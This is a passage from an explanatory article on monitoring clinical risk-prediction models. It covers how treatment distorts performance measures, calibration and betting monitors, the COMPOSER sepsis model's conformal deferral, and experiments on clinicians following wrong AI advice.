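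On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra care, and the model flags 80 of them and 90 other patients. Suppose staff now respond to every alert and prevent half of the deteriorations among flagged patients.

| | Nobody responds to alerts | Staff prevent half of the flagged events |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
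| PPV | 47% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 90% | 86% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay stable | 98% | 98% |

The model is as good as before, and 40 patients are better off, but every measure that involves the flagged patients has got worse. If the ward's scores were well calibrated before staff responded to alerts, the ward now records 6 events per 100 patients where the model predicted 10. With the same allowance and limit as before, the chart that detects too few events would raise an alarm after about 670 patients. The hospital might then retrain the model or switch it off.

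Treatment can also hide a real decline in a model's performance. Suppose a new disease raises every patient's risk by half but leaves the scores unchanged. Without extra care, 150 patients would deteriorate, 120 of them flagged. Staff prevent 60 of these events, so the ward records 90 when the model predicted 100, and neither chart is likely to raise an alarm.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) restate results from a simulation of the first problem that they presented in NEJM AI in 2025. They took a published model of deterioration on hospital wards and changed the records as if doctors had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented more of the events. As the rates of treatment and prevention approached 100%, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed. It fell far below chance because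 nearly all the patients who still had the event were ones the model had scored low. Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital might respond to such a drop by abandoning a model that is working.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In a simplified setting where nobody received the treatment before the model was introduced and high-risk patients receive it afterward, a fall in AUROC means the model helped and a rise means it did harm. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes and is therefore useless for treatment decisions.

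### Following only untreated patients

One response is to check the model only on patients who received standard care, because no additional treatment changed their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the US Food and Drug Administration examined when this is valid (*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, 2024).

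Untreated patients are a selected group, and the selection changes with doctors' trust in the model. Suppose 100 patients each have a 10% risk, another 100 each have a 40% risk, and the model flags the higher-risk group. If doctors treat 20 of the flagged patients, the remaining 180 patients include 10 missed events and 48 false alarms, an error rate of 32%. If doctors trust the model more and treat 80, the error rate among untreated patients drops to 18%. When trust declines, the error rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. In one of the team's simulations, a chart of the overall error rate gave far too many false warnings of drift for this reason.

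Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration at each level of predicted risk. In the example, 40% of the untreated high-risk patients have the event whether there are 80 of them or 20. They prove that this approach is valid if either of two conditions holds.

**Treatment is unrelated to the untreated outcome.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat must not depend on how they would have fared without treatment. This holds if doctors go by the score alone, or by the score and recorded facts that the chart also takes into account. It fails when a doctor notices a sign that isn't in the model's data, such as grey skin, and treats the sickest of the patients with a score of 20%. Perhaps only 15% of the untreated patients with that score then have the event, so the model seems to overestimate risk.

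**The selection bias is constant.** Doctors may use private knowledge as long as it distorts the rate among untreated patients by the same amount over time. If that rate is always 5 percentage points too low, a rise from 15% to 20% shows that the true risk has also risen by 5 points. The assumption fails when doctors change how they use their private knowledge, for example because they begin to distrust the model.

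When the team simulated such a change in doctors' behaviour at the same moment as the drift, the chart's power to detect the drift fell by 30%. They consider this timing unlikely in practice because doctors would have to know exactly when the model began to fail. But a pandemic could easily cause both changes at once, without doctors knowing anything about the model. In spring 2020, doctors changed how they treated patients in the same weeks as the patients changed.

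The method also needs some untreated high-risk patients. The researchers simulated a drift that was largest among these patients, and the more doctors trusted the model, the longer the new chart took to detect it. An older method did much worse. It gives more weight to untreated patients whom doctors would usually have treated, so a patient who had a one-in-five chance of going untreated counts as five. When trust was high, there were hardly any such patients, and the weighted chart never detected the drift. When the drift was equally large among low-risk patients, trust had little effect on how quickly the new chart detected it.

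### A test on data from the pandemic

Feng and colleagues tried their chart on stored records of 2,434 surgical patients at UCSF. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery so that anaesthetists could give preventive drugs to high-risk patients. The researchers trained it on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and then left it unchanged. They counted patients who had received fewer than two of the listed drugs as receiving standard care.

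The researchers used the first 200 patients to estimate the model's initial calibration and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. For each later patient, the program measured how strongly the outcome suggested a change in calibration, and added up this evidence for every possible start date of the change. It set the alarm limit by simulating outcomes for the same patients without any change. The researchers accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

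The new chart and a Bayesian method, which calculates the probability that a change has already happened, both raised an alarm in late 2020. This test therefore shows no advantage for the new chart, although it was more powerful than the Bayesian method in most of the simulations and needs much less computing. The researchers did not run the weighted chart because they did not know each patient's probability of treatment.

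It is also unclear what the chart detected. Feng and colleagues suggest three explanations: a different mix of surgical patients, the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health, and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. The last of these could have changed which patients remained untreated. That might break both conditions and set off an alarm even if the model was as good as before. Two methods that analyse the same patients would both be affected, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model got worse.

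Nobody knows when the calibration changed, so we can't measure how long the test took to detect it. If the change began with the first lockdown in March, the test took more than half a year to raise an alarm, even though nausea after surgery appears within a day or so. The model was probably poor to begin with. When the team retrained it continually, its AUROC only rose from 0.54 to 0.59. They detected no loss of calibration in this updated version after October 2020.

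### Restoring the missing events

Ansari and colleagues object that a chart like this only shows that something has changed, not by how much, and that it loses power as doctors' trust grows, which is when treatment distorts the results most. They propose correcting the measures directly:

true PPV = recorded PPV + events prevented / number of alerts

On the ward, that is 24% + 40/170, or 47%. To estimate the number of events prevented, the hospital first uses its records to estimate how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk. It then compares the total effect of all treatments before and after it introduced the model.

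The correction depends on the estimated treatment effect, which is hard to get right because doctors choose whom to treat. If the estimate is wrong by 10 percentage points and the model leads to one additional treatment for every two alerts, the corrected PPV is wrong by 5 points. If the treatment is a bed in a full intensive care unit, the error nearly disappears because the model can change which patients get a bed but not how many do. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, so it can't be used for models such as Epic's that keep updating a patient's score.

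Random assignment avoids the need for such an estimate. In the CONCERN trial, for example, the icon could not have influenced outcomes in the units that did not have it. But Ansari and colleagues consider it ethically doubtful to keep withholding a model from some patients once it has become standard care. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, show how a hospital that has already run a trial can also use the data from its treated patients. They reweight these patients to resemble people who would or would not have had the event without treatment, then combine them with the untreated group. In their experiments, this identified the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated group alone.

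Chen and colleagues also mention pausing the treatment, though the hospital would have to find other work for the team that provides it. Michigan had a similar opportunity in 2020, because its sepsis model kept calculating scores while the alerts were paused.

Randomising treatment can speed up or slow down the detection of drift, depending on which patients' risk changes. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicted unplanned readmissions, in which patients rated high-risk could get an early follow-up appointment. Randomising the appointments sped up detection when the risk changed for patients who had one. When the risk changed for patients without an appointment, randomising slowed detection, because fewer patients went without one than under ordinary care. A monitoring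 chart that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. The most reliable charts tracked whether predictions were too extreme in any group of patients, rather than the average PPV.

### Models that change one another's data

When a hospital runs several models at once, a successful one can make another look wrong. If alerts about kidney injury prevent deaths, a separate mortality model will seem to overestimate those patients' risk.

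In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this effect with records of 130,000 intensive care patients from New York and Boston. Of the 1,074 deaths in the data for a new mortality model, 404 had followed a kidney injury. The researchers assumed that warnings from an earlier model had prevented some of these injuries, and they changed the linked deaths to survivals. When they assumed that half of the earlier model's correct warnings prevented an injury, 185 deaths became survivals. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity at 90% sensitivity fell from 63% to 54%.

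In another simulation, the team repeatedly retrained a mortality model on records that its own warnings had changed. When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, average specificity fell from 60% to 48%. When 50% did, it fell to 41%. Preventing ten times as many deaths lowered specificity by only 7 more points, so most of the first drop probably has another cause. One possible cause is the team's assumption that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly called safe would die because staff neglected them. The simulation shows that retraining can do this kind of damage, but its figures are a poor guide to how large the damage would be in a real hospital.

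According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published version found that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining and by 8% to 15% for the new mortality model. Vaid and colleagues tried excluding patients whose care a prediction had changed, or marking them in the data. Both methods helped only partly, and both require the hospital to record when staff act on a prediction.

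### Limits on false alarms

Like daily tests at a fixed P value, a CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a monitor that limits the probability of ever raising one, however long it runs.

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists, among recent methods, one that obtains such a limit by treating monitoring as a series of bets. Suppose the hospital starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the true risk is 15%, not the predicted 10%. Each patient with the event multiplies its money by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, and each patient without the event multiplies it by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. If the model is right, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true risk is 15% from the start, the money typically reaches $20 after about 245 patients.

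The drawback is that the hospital steadily loses money while the model is accurate. If the risk rises only after 1,000 patients, the hospital has a tiny fraction of a cent left by then and needs more than 1,100 further patients to reach $20. A CUSUM chart avoids this by resetting at zero, but it lacks the permanent limit on false alarms. In practice, the betting method must spread its bets over many possible dates of change.

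Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy would matter, then test for it with known error rates. Such tests control only the errors due to chance. On the ward where staff prevent half of the flagged events, the recorded outcomes really differ from the predictions, so even a test free of chance errors would raise an alarm about a model that works.

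Dolin and colleagues call the shortage of confirmed outcomes an open problem. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) builds on a method that combines a few confirmed outcomes with many that an AI model has estimated. Suppose an AI model reads 10,000 records and finds sepsis in 8%. Doctors review 200 of the records and find that the AI's figure for those is 2 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 10%. If the AI is usually right, this is more precise than an estimate from the 200 records alone. Doctors have to review records to confirm sepsis cases, so the method could make monitoring a sepsis model much cheaper. It would not shorten the wait for outcomes with a model like Penn's.

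## A sepsis model that declines to score unfamiliar patients

A chart that compares predictions with outcomes needs data from many patients before it can reveal a problem, and the model keeps scoring everyone in the meantime. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), has a safeguard that checks patients one at a time. If a patient's record differs too much from those the model was trained on, the program returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. Researchers call this deferral, because it leaves the judgement to a person.

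*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that collects 40 items of patient data every hour, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. The program gives older measurements less weight, and a small neural network then compresses the record into a list of 40 numbers. If the list passes a check for familiarity, a second network uses it to calculate the risk of sepsis.

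### How the check works

The check uses conformal prediction, a general method for judging how well a new case fits a set of earlier ones. It needs a reference set of past patients and a measure of how unusual a patient is. The program calculates the measure for the new patient and for everyone in the reference set, and then works out

p = (number of reference patients at least as unusual + 1) / (n + 1)

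where n is the size of the reference set. Suppose there are 99 reference patients and 2 of them are at least as unusual as the new one. Then p is 3/100, or 0.03. With a cutoff of 0.05, the model refuses to give a score.

The added 1 counts the new patient. If she comes from the same population as the reference patients, she is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking from most to least unusual. She therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five, so the model wrongly declines to score 5% of familiar patients. This holds even if the measure of unusualness is crude, but the new patient and the reference patients must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping her with any of them would not change the probability of the data.

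Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee holds only on average over all the reference sets a hospital might have drawn. A hospital has just one set, so its true refusal rate can differ from that average. With 99 reference patients, about nine in ten hospitals would have a rate between 2% and 9%. A larger set narrows the range. The guarantee also covers only familiar patients, not the share of unfamiliar ones the model will decline to score.

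COMPOSER differs from the textbook method in several ways. It has two reference sets, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without, and gives no score only if the new patient fits neither. It leaves out the added 1, which hardly matters in a large set. It measures unusualness by comparing the direction of the patient's list of numbers with that of each reference patient's list, so doubling every number in the patient's list would not change the result.

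The most important difference is that the developers selected the reference patients instead of drawing them at random. They excluded records that had too many missing values or that led to badly wrong predictions, and set both limits by trial and error to get the best accuracy, with extra weight on detecting sepsis. A new patient is therefore not exchangeable with the reference patients even in an ordinary year, and the 5% cutoff does not mean that 5% of ordinary patients go unscored.

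### What a pandemic does to the guarantee

When a new disease arrives, the limit on refusals no longer applies. This is partly desirable, because the check is meant to produce more refusals when the patient population changes. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the refused patients are the ones whose scores would have been wrong.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on how much of the guarantee is lost when the patient population changes, for a related use of the method in which the program gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The bound depends on the distance d between the old and new populations, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If all the reference patients come from the old population and the new patient comes from the new one, the loss is at most about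 2d − d². With d = 0.05, the range still contains the true value at least 80% of the time. With d = 0.7, the bound guarantees nothing, though in practice the range may still contain the true value much of the time.

Barber and colleagues recommend giving recent cases more weight, which works well when a population changes slowly. But in the first week of a pandemic, a hospital would have hardly any recent cases to weight.

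*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates the loss into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. COMPOSER's check uses only the inputs, so it can respond only to changed inputs.

### Refusals and false alarms

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on stored records from UCSD and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, and on newer UCSD patients. The table gives the share of hourly checks that ended in a refusal, with the range across these groups.

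| | Patients without sepsis | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

The developers wanted this lower rate among patients with sepsis. In a typical group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had all their septic hours refused, so nearly all patients with sepsis could still set off an alert at some point.

The effect on false alarms is harder to determine. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network with the same number of inputs. On a unit with 20 patients, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. But their PPVs were similar, at 24.3% and 23.0%. These figures are inconsistent. Sepsis was present in about 3% of hours, and the plain network had a specificity of 67%, so at the study's target sensitivity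 of 80% its PPV should have been about 7%. Perhaps the researchers counted alarms differently for the two measures.

Refusal probably doesn't explain the entire drop in false alarms either. The plain network also lacked COMPOSER's way of discounting old measurements. The plain network flagged 33% of the hours without sepsis, while COMPOSER flagged fewer than 10%. That difference is about as large as the share of such hours that COMPOSER refused to score, so refusal could explain the entire drop only if nearly every refused hour would otherwise have produced a false alarm.

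The accuracy results also seem to leave out the hours the model did not score, since they cover 4.9 million of the more than 6 million hours in the study. Excluding a model's hardest cases makes its results look better.

The study does not cover COVID-19. Its most recent patients were admitted between August 2019 and February 2020, and COMPOSER did about as well on them as on earlier patients. This is evidence that its performance was stable over a few ordinary months, but it does not show how the check would behave when a hospital fills with patients who have a new disease.

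### Deaths before and after COMPOSER went live

UCSD switched on COMPOSER's alerts in two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When a score passed the threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's chart saw a warning with the main reasons for it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before that date with 1,152 from the five months after.

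The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The published reduction is larger, at 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives, because Boussina and colleagues compared the 9.5% with a forecast. Their statistical model predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alerts. More than half of the published reduction therefore comes from a predicted rise that did not occur.

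A rise was plausible, because the alerts ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the forecast was based on 23 monthly figures that included only two winters, both with large COVID-19 waves. Boussina and colleagues adjusted for how many patients had COVID-19, along with age, severity, patient numbers and several other factors, which is a lot to estimate from 23 monthly figures.

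The definition of sepsis may also have contributed to the fall in mortality. It required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to order both. The departments recorded 7.2 septic patients a day before the change and 7.9 after it. If some of the additional patients were mild cases that staff would not previously have treated as sepsis, the mortality rate would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The typical severity score was the same in both periods, which is some evidence against this.

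The study had no comparison group from the same months, because both departments got the alerts at once. Mortality fell significantly at only one of them, in a hospital that serves many poor patients. Staff had months of preparation and training, and they carried out the full set of recommended sepsis treatments more often afterwards (53.4% of cases, up from 48.3%). The alerts may well have helped, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the attention that came with them.

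The study also cannot show whether refusing to score patients helped, because no group used COMPOSER without the check for unfamiliar patients. Boussina and colleagues adjusted for COVID-19 but gave no separate results for patients who had it.

### Two other ways to decide when to defer

Many systems defer when the predicted probability itself is uncertain, for example because it is close to 50% or because several versions of a model give different results. This works badly for rare outcomes, because when a model gives almost everyone a low risk, its predictions count as certain for almost everyone, including the patients it misses. At Penn, the cancer outpatients without recent blood tests had an average score of 1.5%. Under this rule, their scores would have counted among the model's most certain. A check like COMPOSER's might have left these patients unscored if its reference set had excluded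 sparse records.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found this weakness without any shift. The study tested models that use records and chest X-rays to identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients. The best standard model had an AUROC of 0.74 when it scored everyone, but averaged 0.71 when it withheld various shares of its least certain predictions. It was often confident and wrong, especially about the rarer conditions. Giving those conditions more weight in training raised the 0.71 average to 0.76.

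Such a rule can overload specialists when the data shift. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) used five neural networks to classify thyroid lumps as cancerous or not, and sent an image to a radiologist when the networks disagreed or gave an intermediate probability. The radiologist received 31% of images from the original collection and 84% from a second collection.

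The comparison is unfair because the second test used a stricter limit on disagreement, which only half of the original images were meant to pass. Under that limit, the share deferred rose from at least about half to 84%. The system did defer more as its performance worsened, with its AUROC falling from 0.94 to 0.79 and its probabilities becoming badly calibrated.

Other models' confidence stays high as their accuracy falls. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, found that refusing the least certain 10% of cases improved accuracy on clean images. The gain shrank to nothing as the researchers degraded the images more, and some models did worse with refusals than without. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), whose tests include cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital, likewise found that refusal stops picking out the hard cases as the test data become less like the training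 data.

The other approach, learned deferral, trains a model on past cases to predict when a clinician would do better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the ideal rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model is 80% sure of its answer, a radiologist who gets 85% of similar images right should decide, but the model should decide if fatigue lowers the radiologist's accuracy to 75%.

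Most such systems assume that the expert's performance never changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right, and it beat the standard method in tests with simulated experts. But it assumes that the patients stay the same. In March 2020 the patients and the doctors' skill at judging them changed together, and there were no past cases to show whether the model or the doctors were better at recognising the new disease.

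In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared the two approaches on about 100,000 photographs of the eye, 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Learned deferral did worse than most of the uncertainty methods, and the gap was clearer when they added noise to the images. One of the two learned systems had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have judged them correctly. On photographs from a new type of camera, every model was so inaccurate that the researchers did not test deferral.

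### When a whole ward becomes unfamiliar

In an ordinary week, unscored cases are spread over many patients and shifts, but a new disease makes many patients unfamiliar at once and for the same reason. Suppose the invented ward of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate, uses a model with a check like COMPOSER's. The model still flags 80% of the deteriorating patients it scores and 10% of the stable patients it scores. In normal times, it leaves 8% of deteriorating patients and 20% of stable patients unscored. When a new disease arrives, it leaves 60% of each group unscored.

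| | Normal times | New disease |
|---|---|---|
| Refused patients | 188 | 600 |
| Refused patients who will deteriorate | 8 | 60 |
| Staff time at 5 minutes per refusal | 16 hours | 50 hours |
| Correct alerts | 74 | 32 |
| False alarms | 72 | 36 |

If staff review every patient the model declines to score, their extra work triples in the weeks when colleagues are ill and beds are full. If they don't, the model flags only 32 of the 100 patients who deteriorate. The check has replaced over-alerting like Michigan's with under-alerting like Penn's. The alerts themselves would not look wrong, because their PPV is still almost one half.

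Much depends on what staff see when the model declines to score a patient. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. In the alert that Boussina and colleagues describe, only a score above the threshold triggers a message, so a nurse would receive no message about an unscored patient, just as with a low-risk one. A hospital could limit the reviews to the most unusual patients, but it would then have to let the model score the rest even though they failed its check, or leave them with neither a score nor a review.

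COMPOSER sometimes declines to score a patient because data are missing, and a blood test might fill the gap. According to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, UCSD plans to let the model seek more data when it has too little for a prediction. That would help with patients whose records are incomplete, though staff would still have to draw the blood. It would not help with a new disease that was absent from the model's training data.

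A language model can do this work instead of a person. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that passed COMPOSER's borderline scores to a language model, which searched the doctors' and nurses' notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. Karandeep Singh, who had led the Michigan committee, is a co-author. Among 754 emergency patients in May and June 2024, the PPV rose from 25% to 58% with no loss of sensitivity. The language model reviews uncertain scores rather than unfamiliar patients, and the researchers have not tested it during an upheaval. In early 2020, its list of conditions that resemble sepsis would not have included COVID-19.

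### A rising refusal rate as an alarm

A surge in patients the model declines to score overloads staff, but it also gives the hospital a warning within days. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 new patients a week and the model normally declines to score 15% of them. Chance would typically move the weekly count of 150 up or down by about 11. If the rate rises to 20%, the count reaches 200, far outside that range, and the hospital can see this before it knows any patient's outcome. It should count each patient once, because hourly checks on the same person usually give the same result.

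*Making AI Algorithms Safer*, a blog post by COMPOSER's developers, compares the model's check for unfamiliar patients to a circuit breaker that cuts the power when someone plugs an appliance into the wrong socket. The developers proposed using weekly or monthly refusal rates as a trigger for updating the model, but they have not published a test of this idea in a pandemic. Like the Toronto monitor, this approach needs no outcome data, but it identifies the individual patients who don't fit, so a doctor can read their records and look for what they have in common.

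A surge in refusals can also have a harmless cause, such as a change in what staff record. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this kind of change clinical presence shift. For example, if nurses in protective clothing take fewer measurements, the model may refuse more often even though the patients are no different.

A hospital can also stop the refusals by adding the new patients to the reference set, which makes them count as familiar, but this doesn't retrain the network that calculates their risk. Before adding them, the hospital should wait for their outcomes and use those to check or retrain the model.

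A steady refusal rate is weak evidence that the model is still accurate, because the check misses patients who look familiar but whose risk has changed. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain combination of fever, fast pulse and raised white cell count used to develop bacterial sepsis, but after a new virus arrives only 8% do. Their records look the same as before, so p doesn't change and the model still gives a risk of 20%. If Finlayson and colleagues are right about the fevers at Michigan, COMPOSER's check would have let through many of the false alarms there, because those patients resembled its reference patients with sepsis.

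## Whether clinicians notice a wrong prediction

COMPOSER leaves patients with unfamiliar records to a clinician's judgement. If it gives any other patient a wrong score, only the clinician who reads the score can stop the error from affecting care. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that this arrangement relies on people to check AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

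Michigan's nurses noticed in 2020 that they were getting too many alerts. Recognising that the prediction for a particular patient is wrong is a different task, and researchers have tested it mostly with written cases.

### Biased advice on respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

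The first two cases came without AI advice. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw each prediction explained by a heatmap, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

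| Advice | Accuracy | Change from no advice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each judgement was either right or wrong, so random guessing would score 50%. Biased advice removed about half of the participants' advantage over guessing, and it lowered their accuracy almost four times as much as accurate advice raised it. By these figures, a model that gave no explanations and gave biased advice in one case out of five would leave clinicians no more accurate than having no model.

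According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that participants diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. A false sepsis alert could likewise lead clinicians to diagnose sepsis in a patient who does not have it.

The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps highlighted the bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some participants still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour had expected them to notice. A heatmap shows which areas influenced the prediction but not why, so a clinician has to work out that highlighted bones mean the model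 is estimating age.

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study can't rule out that they recover more than half of it or that they do nothing. But the fault that Finlayson and colleagues suspect at Michigan would be much harder to spot in an explanation than the fault in this study. The explanation for a false alert would list a high temperature and a fast pulse, which are good reasons to suspect sepsis.

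The participants had a median age of 34 and answered a web survey without examining a patient. Older clinicians at the bedside might do better.

### Experience, training and explanations

Experience seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

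The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. This resembles what happens when a model drifts, as staff learn over months that its advice is usually sound and then the advice gets worse without notice. The 30% error rate was probably higher than most hospitals would tolerate, but it should also have made the errors easier to notice.

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) found physicians more resilient to wrong advice in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which covers the version published in August 2026, wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more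 than experienced doctors did.

The physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion. Hospital alerts usually arrive before the clinician has formed one. A nurse who receives a sepsis warning has often not yet examined the patient that day, and so begins any examination already knowing the model's prediction.

Training physicians in the weaknesses of AI may not stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians,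 the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice.

The average gap between the two groups understates the effect of the errors, since only three of the six cases contained them. If the groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the faulty ones was about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of that gap may be help that the other group got from good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

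A larger experiment appears to support giving clinicians explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw a language model's diagnosis with its step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

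The study's own figures on wrong advice don't support this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only the diagnosis. The benefit must have come mostly from cases where the model was right. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did much worse, giving the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. These percentages are based on between four and seven wrong diagnoses per format, so a single hard case could change them substantially.

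None of these experiments focused on ward nurses, although they receive many of a hospital's alerts. Most participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) were nurses (59 of 68), but it is a pilot study.

Evidence from routine practice is older. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms seemed to help radiologists in early studies, but Finlayson and colleagues cite later analyses in which radiologists did worse with it than without it.

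### Sixty patients with immediate results

A clinician who accepts one wrong prediction might still learn from what happens to the patient. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this under conditions far better for learning than those on a ward. They showed 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

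In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were uninformative. But the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

The labels produced some of the evidence that seemed to confirm them, because physicians were less likely to treat patients who weren't labelled "highly sensitive". A physician who treated patients at the average rates would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only 14 of the others. Among treated patients, which is the fair comparison, the recovery rates were equal. Performativity can therefore distort a doctor's memory of outcomes as well as a hospital's records.

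In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated the drug at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. To see that it was useless, they needed to consider the patients they had not treated.

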